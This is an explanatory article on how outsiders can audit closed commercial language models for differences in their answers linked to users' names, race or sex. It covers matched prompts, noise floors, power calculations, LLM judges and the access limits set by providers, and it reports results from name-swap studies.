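# Identity-linked response differences in closed commercial language models and how to audit them

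## What are identity-linked response differences, and what does closed access hide?

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes answer the same request differently when a detail in it signals a different kind of person. For example, two buyers might ask how much to offer for a used bicycle in identical words, except that one names the seller as Jamal Washington and the other as Logan Becker. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko and two colleagues tested GPT-4 with pairs of requests like this. In an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), Nyarko said the model suggested about 75 dollars when the seller had a Black-sounding name and 150 when the name sounded white. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so the design of the test matters more now than the dollar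 amounts.

A single pair of replies proves little. Models pick each word partly at random, so the same buyer might get 75 dollars one time and 90 the next with no change of name. The noise floor is how often the answer changes when the identical prompt is repeated. A gap between Jamal and Logan counts as a difference only if it persists over many repetitions and exceeds that floor. Differences can also be non-monetary, as when a model refuses one version of the prompt and answers the other, or tells one user to see a doctor and the other to rest. A counterfactual audit sends the same prompt several times, changes only the signal of identity, and compares the replies.

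The bicycle test required only sending text and reading the replies, which is usually all an outsider can do. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models. Their developers keep the weights, the billions of trained numbers that determine a model's behaviour, private, and everyone else sees only input and output. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, anyone with the hardware can download the weights and examine the model's internals.

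### Cues, and whose identity they signal

An identity cue is anything in the input that signals who a person is. An explicit cue states the group ("I'm Black"), while an implicit cue only suggests it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) includes several versions of one health question, in which a user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. In one version, a stored note gives the user's name as Tyrone. In another, the grammar shifts to African American Vernacular English ("I done had unexplained weight loss"). A third version places a Black man's earlier chat with a model, about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric drive, before the question. A fourth uses the only explicit cue of these, a note that the user is a Black male.

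The language of a prompt is also a cue, since a question in Spanish or Yoruba suggests something about the asker, but translation changes all the other words too. Cues generally change more than the asker's apparent identity. The Cadillac conversation introduces cars into a medical question, and dialect changes the grammar.

A persona is a described character, and tests use personas in two different ways. Some present the persona as the user's profile, which shows how the model treats such a person. Others give the model the persona as a role, for example by telling it to imagine being an Asian woman and describe itself, which shows how the model portrays such a person.

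A gap in the suggested bicycle price is a third-person difference because the user is asking about the seller, while a gap in the medical advice is a first-person difference because Tyrone is the user. Research on algorithmic fairness long concentrated on third-person decisions such as loans, sentencing and résumé screening. But ChatGPT's users more often want help with their own résumé than with screening someone else's, as Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) observe in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's study of user names. First-person differences are also harder to notice, because a user like Tyrone sees only his own answer and has no second reply to compare it with.

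### When a difference is a fault

Personalisation is adaptation to a user, while bias is a difference between groups where the right answer does not depend on the group. A veteran who writes in despair may be well served by the number of a veterans' crisis line, which would be little use to most other people. To test for bias, Tonneau and colleagues asked models what starting salary to request for several jobs, including a software engineering post in Seattle, given a computer science degree and three years of freelance work. The prompt included every legitimate basis for setting pay, so if the figure changed with race or gender, that was bias. They chose their medical and legal questions by the same rule.

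In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found 32 that a model could pass perfectly by ignoring groups altogether. Such a model would get many questions wrong. For example, the US draft applies to men and not to women, and a clothing shop that bans headwear can refuse to allow a baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab.

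Wang and colleagues therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half of each set calls for a distinction between two groups and half calls for equal treatment. On the first half they compute

$$\mathrm{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}$$

where A counts the answers that pick the correct group, B those that pick the other group, and C those that treat both alike. A model blind to groups scores 0 and random guessing scores a third. A companion score, CtxtAware, captures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should.

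Four of the eight sets rest on facts, and four rest on values that people can reasonably reject. One of the value sets assumes that mistaking a Muslim for a terrorist does more harm than mistaking an atheist for one. A model may fail the factual sets because it lacks the relevant knowledge, regardless of how it handles groups, so *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves those sets out.

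Some response differences are hard to judge. In the Stanford HAI interview, Nyarko imagined a chatbot that gives more cautious investment advice to users with Black-sounding names. These users have less money on average, and people with less money should generally take fewer risks, so the advice might even leave users more satisfied. Nyarko did not rule the practice out, but insisted that it should be someone's conscious decision, never an accident of training. A chatbot can also ask users how much they can afford to lose, which makes guessing from a name hard to defend.

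The formal version of "the answer should not depend on the group" comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome y and every group a′ to which the person could have belonged. Here a is the person's actual group under a protected attribute such as race, and x is whatever else the predictor can observe about the person. The subscript on Ŷ means "set the attribute to this value and let the consequences follow", while the background factors that nobody observes stay as they are. In words: for any given person, each prediction would have been just as likely had that person belonged to another group.

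Leaving race out of the data does not prevent unfair treatment by race. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that sets prices by car colour because aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without ever using race.

The red car example also shows what a name swap can miss. Under the formal definition, changing a person's race changes whatever race influences, including the colour of the car. An auditor who replaces Jamal with Logan in a prompt changes only the name, and the car stays red. If the two quotes match, the name made no difference to the price, but the car's colour may still have raised both quotes.

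*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related objection that, before applying the criterion, someone has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. For example, they have to decide whether Jamal, had he been white, would live on the same street and be selling the same bicycle. A prompt pair keeps both details the same by construction. That seems sensible for a chatbot, since the model has only the text to go on, but it means that an audit that finds no gap has shown something narrower than counterfactual fairness.

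### The correspondence audit

Swapping names to test for discrimination is a method from labour economics. Surveys can show that Black workers earn less than white workers with similar recorded skills, but employers see things that surveys don't record, so the gap could have causes other than discrimination. Researchers tried to address this by sending matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but the actors were never quite alike, they knew what the study was for, and they were expensive. In a correspondence audit, researchers instead send fictitious written applications under different names and count the replies. The method has British precedents going back to 1970.

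The classic American study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They took real résumés from job websites, disguised them, and sorted them into stronger and weaker ones. From Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979, they chose names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, which race they associated with it. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records but which many people did not identify that way.

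Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They sent most employers two strong résumés and two weak ones, and randomly chose one of each to carry a Black-sounding name. The other two carried white-sounding names. Each group of names appeared on 2,435 résumés, and 9.65 percent of those with white-sounding names brought a callback for an interview, compared with 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, only they could explain the gap, which was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding names, a difference that the overall averages don't show.

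Even with nearly 5,000 résumés, some subgroups were small. Among women applying for sales jobs, with about 500 résumés in each group, the rates were 8.37 and 6.83 percent, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. An audit's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of its size would reliably find. For smaller differences, a finding of "no significant difference" means very little. A researcher who wants to claim that no meaningful difference exists needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference lies within a margin fixed in advance.

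Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their study measured callbacks rather than job offers. They also noted that some employers may overlook a name or fail to connect it with race, and that people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group. The problems with names apply to language models in much the same way.

In one respect, though, models suit the method better than employers do. An employer who gets the same résumé under two names may well become suspicious, but an auditor can ask a model the same question thousands of times, each in a fresh conversation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this as one reason why the ability to query a system should be the minimum for any audit. Another reason it gives is that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only of the system the auditor queried, which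 may differ from the one the public uses.

### What closed access hides

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into grades. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as the probabilities from which the model draws its next token (a word or piece of a word). White-box access lets the auditor retrain the model and inspect its weights and activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt). Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

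Open weights give an outsider white-box access, usually without the training data. Outsiders can reach a closed model in two ways. The API is a paid programming interface through which software sends prompts and receives replies. The chat interface is a consumer product, such as the ChatGPT website, that adds hidden instructions, memory, tools and filters. The system prompt is the set of instructions that a provider or developer places before the user's message.

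| What the auditor can see or set | Open weights | API | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | No |
| Internal activations | Yes | No | No |
| Token probabilities | Yes | Some models; several recent ones withhold them | No |
| Random seed | Yes | Absent, or without a guarantee | No |
| Exact version | Yes, the auditor holds the files | Often a dated name; some names move to new models | At most a product name |
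| System prompt | Auditor writes it | Auditor writes their own | Provider writes it and often hides it |

Auditors need far fewer queries when they can see token probabilities. Suppose a model would answer "yes" with probability 0.62 to a prompt that names Jamal and 0.66 to the same prompt with the name Logan. An auditor who can see these probabilities needs to send each version only once, while one who sees only the answers must send each more than 2,000 times for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level.

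Providers have been restricting access to token probabilities. Dong (2025) announced them for Google's Gemini in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, describing the model's reasoning as "no longer a black box". By 2026 Google's 3.x models had stopped returning them, and the answer to J_Kvt's thread on the company's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, was that this is intended. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as supporting neither token probabilities nor a custom temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, that route ignores requests for token probabilities, and recent Claude models reject any temperature below 1. Auditors of such models can no longer reduce the randomness and have to average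 it out over more queries.

The seed is a number that starts the random draw, so a researcher can reuse it to repeat a run exactly. OpenAI has deprecated the seed and promises only a best effort at repeatable output, according to its API reference page *Create chat completion*. Tonneau and colleagues ran their two open models with three seeds each but ran GPT-5.2 only once, because the API did not support seeds.

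With open weights, researchers can also look for the cause of a difference. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* describes experiments that disable sets of neurons to test whether they encode a principle of equal or of different treatment. Nobody outside OpenAI can run such experiments on GPT-6, so researchers may be tempted to study Llama and draw conclusions about ChatGPT.

Findings from open models may not hold for closed ones. The models learn from different text and go through different post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds to people. Eloundou and colleagues found that post-training greatly reduced harmful stereotyping in OpenAI's models. Open models in academic tests tend to be small. A closed system may also contain input and output filters. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor cannot examine these filters separately from the model.

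Tonneau and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave favourable answers to their legal questions less often when the cue signalled a Black user, by amounts that varied with the cue. With GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured white users. Someone who had tested only Llama would have wrongly expected GPT-5.2 to disadvantage Black users consistently. The comparison cannot separate the effect of closed weights from that of size or training.

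## How is a difference measured when only the model's output can be seen?

Suppose a landlord asks a model whether to accept a rental applicant, and the prompt gives the applicant's income, savings, references and name. An auditor wants to know whether the answer changes when the name is Jamal Washington rather than Logan Becker. With a closed model, the auditor can only send both versions repeatedly and count how often each gets a "Yes". The hard parts are choosing the questions, deciding how many replies to collect, and separating an effect of the name from the ordinary variation in the model's replies.

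### Building matched prompts

The questions should have right answers that do not depend on identity. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) asked a doctor to confirm that a patient's demographics had no bearing on whether each symptom needed medical attention. Their questions about government benefits included every fact relevant to eligibility. For medical and legal topics, they wrote more questions than they needed and kept those on which each model was least certain. Uncertain questions make a test more sensitive, because a name can hardly change the answers of a model that says "Yes" 99.9 percent of the time. But these questions may also exaggerate how often identity matters in ordinary use, where many questions are easy.

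The auditor then writes versions of each question that differ only in the identity cue. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, presented each medical case with eight patient identities (four races and two sexes) and kept every other word the same. They used at least two names for each identity, because if DeShawn is the only Black man's name in a test, the auditor can't tell whether the model is reacting to the name or to race. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, included control versions, one that mentioned the patient's eye colour and one with an invented word for a nationality. If eye colour changes the answers as often as race does, the model may just be sensitive to small changes in wording.

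The auditor sends each prompt several times, each time in a new conversation, with the versions in random order. If all the Jamal prompts went out on Monday and all the Logan prompts on Tuesday, the auditor could mistake an overnight model update for an effect of the name. Young and Matthews reached most of their hosted models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. They fixed one provider for each model and blocked substitutions, since providers may run the same model at different numerical precision. They also saved every request, reply and timestamp.

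An unintended difference between prompts can invalidate a comparison. In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the model declined one prompt about the reference patient, and they sent it again with an added explanation that the cases were synthetic. The prompts about the other patients lacked this explanation, so the researchers had to discard the comparisons at that step.

Scoring is easy when the reply is "Yes", "No" or a number. Refusals and garbled replies need their own category, because an auditor who drops them will miss a model that refuses Jamal's prompts more often than Logan's. Young and Matthews tested separately whether invalid replies depended on the patient's identity.

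### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

Where an API returns token probabilities, one call per version can replace thousands of samples. Kearney and colleagues, who ran the open-weight models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, used the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two permitted answers:

$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

This measure can hide refusals. Suppose a model given Jamal's name begins its response with "Yes" 30 percent of the time, "No" 10 percent, and a refusal 60 percent. For Logan's name, the figures are 60, 20 and 20 percent. The formula gives 0.75 for both, although the model refuses three times as often with Jamal's name. An auditor should therefore also report how much probability falls outside the permitted answers.

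OpenAI's API reference still documents an option that returns the probability of each output token and of up to 20 alternatives, but not every model supports it. GPT-6 Astra lacks the option, and developers in a forum thread titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that several models in the earlier GPT-5 series rejected such requests. The error message said that reasoning models do not support the feature. Google's 3.x models don't return probabilities either, and neither does Claude, at least through its OpenAI-compatible route. An audit of a leading closed model in late 2026 will therefore generally have to rely on sampling.

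Even if providers restored the option, it would help less than it used to, because a reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. That text has usually determined the answer by the time the model gives it, so the probability of "Yes" at that point will be close to 0 or 1. To estimate the overall chance of "Yes", the auditor would still have to sample many chains.

Repeated sampling estimates the same quantity by counting. If 620 of 1,000 replies are "Yes", the estimate is 0.62, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. OpenAI's older chat endpoint can return up to 128 replies to a single request, but those replies all come from the same moment, so the auditor should spread requests over time.

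A working seed makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the true chance of "Yes" is 0.62 for Jamal and 0.66 for Logan. With independent draws, the two replies differ 46 percent of the time, mostly by luck. With a shared draw, ideally, any draw that gives Jamal a "Yes" also gives Logan one, so the replies differ only 4 percent of the time. Young and Matthews paired replies by seed for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in November 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, which they reached through Google's cloud service, accepted no seed, and the seed they sent to Beam, another hosted model, had no effect. Since OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting, auditors can't count on this method for newer models.

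### The noise floor

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the two versions get different answers:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[Y_i^{J} \neq Y_i^{L}\right]$$

Here n is the number of questions, and Y is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The superscripts stand for Jamal and Logan, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ. Young and Matthews point out that researchers often report this figure but rarely compare it with how many answers change when they rerun the same prompt.

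That comparison requires the noise floor. If the auditor sends question i to the model R times without changing anything and gets k "Yes" replies, then k(R − k) of the R(R − 1)/2 possible pairs of replies disagree. The floor is the average share of disagreeing pairs:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{k_i\,(R-k_i)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

For example, ten replies that split seven to three disagree in 21 of 45 pairs, or 47 percent. Ten identical replies give zero.

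Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this floor for a clinical agent, a model that takes a patient through triage, tests, prescribing and record-keeping in five calls. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each with the same patient description and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7 percent of pairs of decisions disagreed (374 of 4,320). The rate was 2.2 percent for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for flagging caution over controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that flag, so some of the inconsistency may come from a vague question. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, and the two smallest models had the lowest and highest values. An auditor therefore needs to measure the floor separately for each model and question.

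Lowering the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, doesn't always remove the disagreement. It did so in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. But when they sent requests at temperature 0 to an open-weight model hosted by the company Groq, 2.3 percent of pairs disagreed. One known cause is that servers process many users' requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences depend on which requests share a batch. Temperature 0 also changes what the audit tests. A cue that moves the chance of "Yes" from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the answer, while one that moves it from 0.60 to 0.90 has no visible effect. An audit of a public product that samples at random should therefore also sample at random.

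An estimate of the noise floor can also mislead if it comes from a different system than the one being audited. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit of emergency triage by Young and Matthews, ran 500 cases twice at temperature 0 to estimate the noise in Gemini 3 Flash. They ran the repeats through one hosting service and the main audit through another, so they could offer the result only as the closest available estimate.

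It is tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and call the rest bias, but this doesn't work. Let p and q be the chances of "Yes" for Jamal and Logan on one question. With independent draws, the chance that the replies differ is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is the average of the two versions' noise floors, and the name's effect adds only its square. An effect of ten percentage points adds one point to the flip rate, and an effect of two points adds 0.04 points. Suppose Jamal gets "Yes" 50 percent of the time and Logan 60 percent. Their replies will differ 50 percent of the time, but so will two replies to the Jamal prompt. An auditor who compared the flip rate with Jamal's floor would see no excess, even though Jamal is at a ten-point disadvantage.

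An audit can just as easily mistake random variation for an effect of identity. In a four-case pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, 6 of 24 decisions changed when the patient was instead described as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. But 5 of 24 also changed when they repeated the reference patient unchanged.

### Estimating the contrast

A flip rate throws away direction. The paired contrast keeps it, by subtracting one version's answer from the other's on each question and averaging:

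$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^{J}-Y_i^{L}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

SE is the standard error, the typical amount by which the average would vary from one audit to the next, and s is the standard deviation of the individual differences. If Jamal gets "Yes" on 55 percent of questions and Logan on 57 percent, the contrast is −2 percentage points. Noise makes the contrast less precise but does not bias it.

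For yes-or-no answers, McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose answers differ. If the name makes no difference, each of those pairs is equally likely to favour Jamal or Logan. If 40 of 60 such pairs favour Logan, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance just over 1 percent of the time.

The average difference between groups can be zero even when a model treats them differently, because opposite effects can cancel out. For example, a model might favour Jamal for cheap flats and Logan for expensive ones. Kearney and colleagues therefore reported both the overall direction of the difference and the share of questions on which replies differed significantly between groups. That share must also be compared with a baseline, since at the 5 percent level about one question in twenty will show a significant difference by chance even if the groups are treated alike.

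When an audit repeats many questions in several wordings, the replies fall into clusters. A mixed-effects model is a regression that takes this into account. For yes-or-no replies it can take the form

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{1-P(Y_{ij}=1)} = \alpha + \beta\,G_{ij} + u_i + v_i\,G_{ij}$$

where j numbers the replies to question i, and G is 1 if the prompt carries Jamal's name and 0 if it carries Logan's. The constant α sets the overall rate of "Yes", and u lets each question have a higher or lower rate of its own. β is the average effect of the name, and v lets the effect vary between questions. The scale is log odds, so at a base rate of 50 percent a shift of two percentage points corresponds to a β of about 0.08. An analyst who leaves out v assumes that the name has the same effect on every question, and may then be too confident about questions that the audit did not ask.

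Testing many groups or questions creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their second study, of which about 69 would be expected to be significant by chance if there were no real effects. The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. With seven comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, and counts every result up to that rank as significant. The auditor should choose the comparisons and the correction before seeing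 the data.

### How many replies are enough?

Suppose that the model says "Yes" about half the time and the auditor wants to detect a difference of two percentage points. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detection (the test's power) with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the auditor compares two separate groups of replies, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} = 9{,}800$$

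Here p is the base rate, δ is the difference to detect, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power.

Pairing reduces this number because the two versions of a question tend to get the same answer. An applicant with a high income gets a "Yes" under either name, and one with no income gets a "No". If the paired replies have a correlation ρ of 0.8, then

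$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1}{0.02^2} = 1{,}960 \text{ pairs}$$

or 3,920 replies in all instead of 19,600. Because the difference enters as a square, halving it quadruples the sample. To detect one percentage point, the auditor needs 39,200 replies per group or 7,840 pairs. (Young and Matthews paid 66 cents for 3,120 short replies from GPT-4.1 mini, though longer replies from larger models cost far more.)

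The auditor can calculate the correlation from the noise floor instead of guessing it. When the effect is small and the two replies are independent draws, the variance of the paired differences is about equal to the floor F, so the audit needs roughly 7.84 F/δ² pairs. A correlation of 0.8 at a 50 percent base rate corresponds to a floor of 10 percent. The table applies this formula to the floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured.

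| Model | Where it ran | Noise floor | Pairs needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Researchers' computer | 2.5% | about 500 |
| Claude Sonnet | Provider | 6.7% | about 1,300 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Provider | 8.7% | about 1,700 |
| Mistral 7B | Researchers' computer | 9.5% | about 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Researchers' computer | 21.5% | about 4,200 |
| Phi-3 mini | Researchers' computer | 23.7% | about 4,600 |

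These floors come from only 16 cases, so they are rough. For Haiku, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.6 to 11.7 percent, which puts the number of pairs between 1,100 and 2,300.

The calculation also assumes that each pair comes from a different question. An auditor could instead collect 1,960 pairs by asking 20 questions 98 times each, but if the effect of a name varies from question to question, those 20 may not be typical. With m questions, r pairs per question, and a variance of τ² in the true effect between questions, the variance of the estimate is

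$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{D}) \approx \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{F}{m\,r}$$

Repetition reduces only the second term. If effects typically vary by five points between questions (τ = 0.05), the audit with 20 questions can reliably detect only differences of 3.7 points or more, compared with about 2 points for an audit with 1,960 questions. Young and Matthews note that with only six cases, their case-level test could not produce a p-value below 0.031. Holm's correction for seven identities requires 0.0071, so no result from those cases could have been significant after correction, however biased the model was.

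After an audit, the same arithmetic gives the minimum detectable effect:

$$\mathrm{MDE} = 2.80 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An audit with 30 pairs and a floor of 10 percent has a minimum detectable effect of about 16 percentage points, so it could easily miss substantial discrimination.

For an equivalence test, the auditor sets a margin Δ, the largest difference that would count as negligible, and checks whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside it:

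$$-\Delta < \bar{D} - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{D} + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \Delta$$

Suppose the observed difference is half a point and the equivalence margin is two points. With 1,960 pairs, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.7 points, which supports a claim of equivalence. With 30 pairs, it runs from −9 to 10 points, which is too wide to support any claim. If the true difference is zero, the auditor needs about 2,140 pairs for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence.

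The conclusion depends heavily on the margin, meaning how large a difference is treated as negligible. Young and Matthews allowed one point on a ten-point pain scale, half the change that matters clinically to a patient. They acknowledged that this was generous because the clinical benchmark describes changes within patients with chronic pain rather than bias between groups. They also reported results for margins of half a point and a quarter of a point. Other areas may have no such benchmark. A two-point difference in rental approvals might look negligible in one conversation but affect thousands of applicants if many landlords use the same model.

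### Scoring open-ended replies

Most real replies are paragraphs of advice, so someone has to read thousands of them to find out whether a model is more condescending to Jamal than to Logan. Auditors usually give this job to a second model, called the judge. The auditor writes a rubric, such as "Does this reply explain things that the user evidently already knows?", and the judge scores each reply or chooses between two. Eloundou and colleagues used a language model this way to compare ChatGPT's replies to users with different names.

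To validate a judge, the auditor has people score a random sample of the same replies without seeing the identity cue or the judge's scores. Raw agreement can mislead when the fault is rare. If the judge and a human each call 10 percent of replies condescending, they will agree on 82 percent by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Agreement of 90 percent in this example gives a kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The auditor should also measure how well human raters agree with one another, since a judge can hardly be expected to match people who disagree among themselves.

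Random errors by the judge shrink the measured difference. If the judge catches 90 percent of condescending replies and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, a true gap of two percentage points will appear as 1.6, and the audit will need roughly 50 percent more replies to detect it.

Errors that depend on the group are worse, because they create a gap where none exists. A judge that wrongly flags 12 percent of acceptable replies to Jamal and 10 percent of those to Logan produces a difference of about two percentage points by itself. A high overall kappa would not rule this out. The auditor would need human labels for more than 3,500 acceptable replies per name to detect this discrepancy, and labeling that many would largely defeat the purpose of using a judge.

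A cheaper check is to audit the judge with matched prompts. The auditor presents the same reply once as an answer to Jamal and once as an answer to Logan, then compares the scores. Any consistent gap comes from the judge. Hiding the user's name from the judge also helps, but the reply may still reveal who the user is, for instance by greeting Jamal or copying his dialect. Judges also tend to give higher scores to longer replies, the reply they see first, and text from their own model family. Randomising the order of the two replies deals with the order bias, and using judges from several developers reduces the bias towards their own model family. These steps do not remove a prejudice that the judge shares with the people who validated it.

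Auditors can avoid a judge altogether by measuring how far apart the replies are. In their audit of speech models, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, converted each spoken reply into a list of numbers that represents its wording and sound, so that similar replies have similar numbers. They then computed

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[d(x,\tilde{x})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[d(x,x^{*})\right]$$

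The measure is the average distance between replies to the same sentence in two different voices, minus the distance between replies to repeated renderings of one voice. The subtraction removes variation that occurs even when the voice stays the same. A positive result shows that the speaker's voice affected the replies, but someone still has to read them to judge which were better.

### Can an API reveal how a model processes a cue?

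A model may give two groups identical answers but process them differently before it answers. Psychologists study hidden associations in people with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly someone sorts words and faces under different rules. Many people are slower when Black faces share a key with pleasant words than when white faces do.

Some bias tests for language models use only the model's answers, so they work with any API that returns text. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test in which the model assigns each word in a list to one of two groups, for example "office" and "kitchen" to Ben or Julia. The score is the sum of the shares of stereotypical choices in two word categories, minus 1, so a model with no preference scores 0.

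In the preprint *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured the processing itself by replacing reaction time with the number of tokens that a reasoning model generates before it answers. One prompt instructs the model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", and another reverses the rule. The model then has to sort a name such as Steve. If it uses more tokens under the reversed rule, Lee and Lai take this as a sign of greater effort. Lai's research on measuring processing later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in November 2026.

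This measure does work through an API. Lee and Lai made 12,920 calls each to OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and ran two smaller open-weight models themselves. All except Claude used more tokens for the counter-stereotypical rule in most of the ten tests. On race and gender, Claude used more tokens for the stereotypical rule, which Lee and Lai attribute to safety training that made it flag or reject some stereotypical pairings. If they are right, the token count partly reflects how a developer trained the model to handle sensitive topics.

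Providers also return less precise token counts than an open model gives. OpenAI reported o3-mini's reasoning tokens only in multiples of 64, so true counts of 64 and 65 could appear as 64 and 128. Anthropic reported a single total for reasoning and answer combined. This mattered little when the answer was one or two tokens long, but with a page of advice an auditor could not have separated the reasoning tokens from the answer tokens. Providers have less reason to withhold token counts than token probabilities, because they charge by the token. OpenAI's chat endpoint still reports usage for each request.

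More tokens may not mean more effort. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which deleting half of a model's reasoning text barely reduced its performance, and quotes Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, cautioning that the text may have no link to the final answer. The token-count test also measures how a model follows an artificial sorting rule, so an auditor can't use a gap in token counts to determine whether Jamal would get the flat.

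## Do closed models judge people differently by name, race or sex?

GPT-4 suggested a lower price for a bicycle when the seller was named Jamal than when he was named Logan. The seller stood to lose money but never saw the conversation. Employers, lenders and doctors can also ask a model about people who don't know about it. Early audits of closed models found many differences in responses about third parties, some against women and minorities and some in their favour. A large test of pain treatment in November 2026 found almost none.

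### Early audits found differences in both directions

The bicycle prices come from *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025). The researchers wrote requests about 14 matters: buying a bicycle, a car or a house, the result of a chess match, three elections, the ranking of new athletes in four sports, and starting salaries for three jobs. They wrote three versions of each request, one with no details, one with a description, and one with a description and a relevant number, such as the bicycle's market value. They put each of 40 names that Americans strongly associate with a particular race into each of the 42 resulting templates, and sent each combination to GPT-4 100 times, which produced 168,000 replies.

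| Request to GPT-4 | Details in the prompt | Average, Black-sounding names | Average, white-sounding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle | None | $74 | $154 |
| | Make, model, year | $338 | $342 |
| | The same, plus a $500 valuation | $394 | $394 |
| Offer for a house | None | $351,640 | $348,488 |
| | Size, age, city | $275,710 | $302,528 |
| | The same, plus a $500,000 valuation | $449,412 | $449,675 |
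| Chance of winning a city council seat | None | 43% | 43% |
| | Candidate's background | 43% | 43% |
| | The same, plus $300,000 raised | 45% | 52% |

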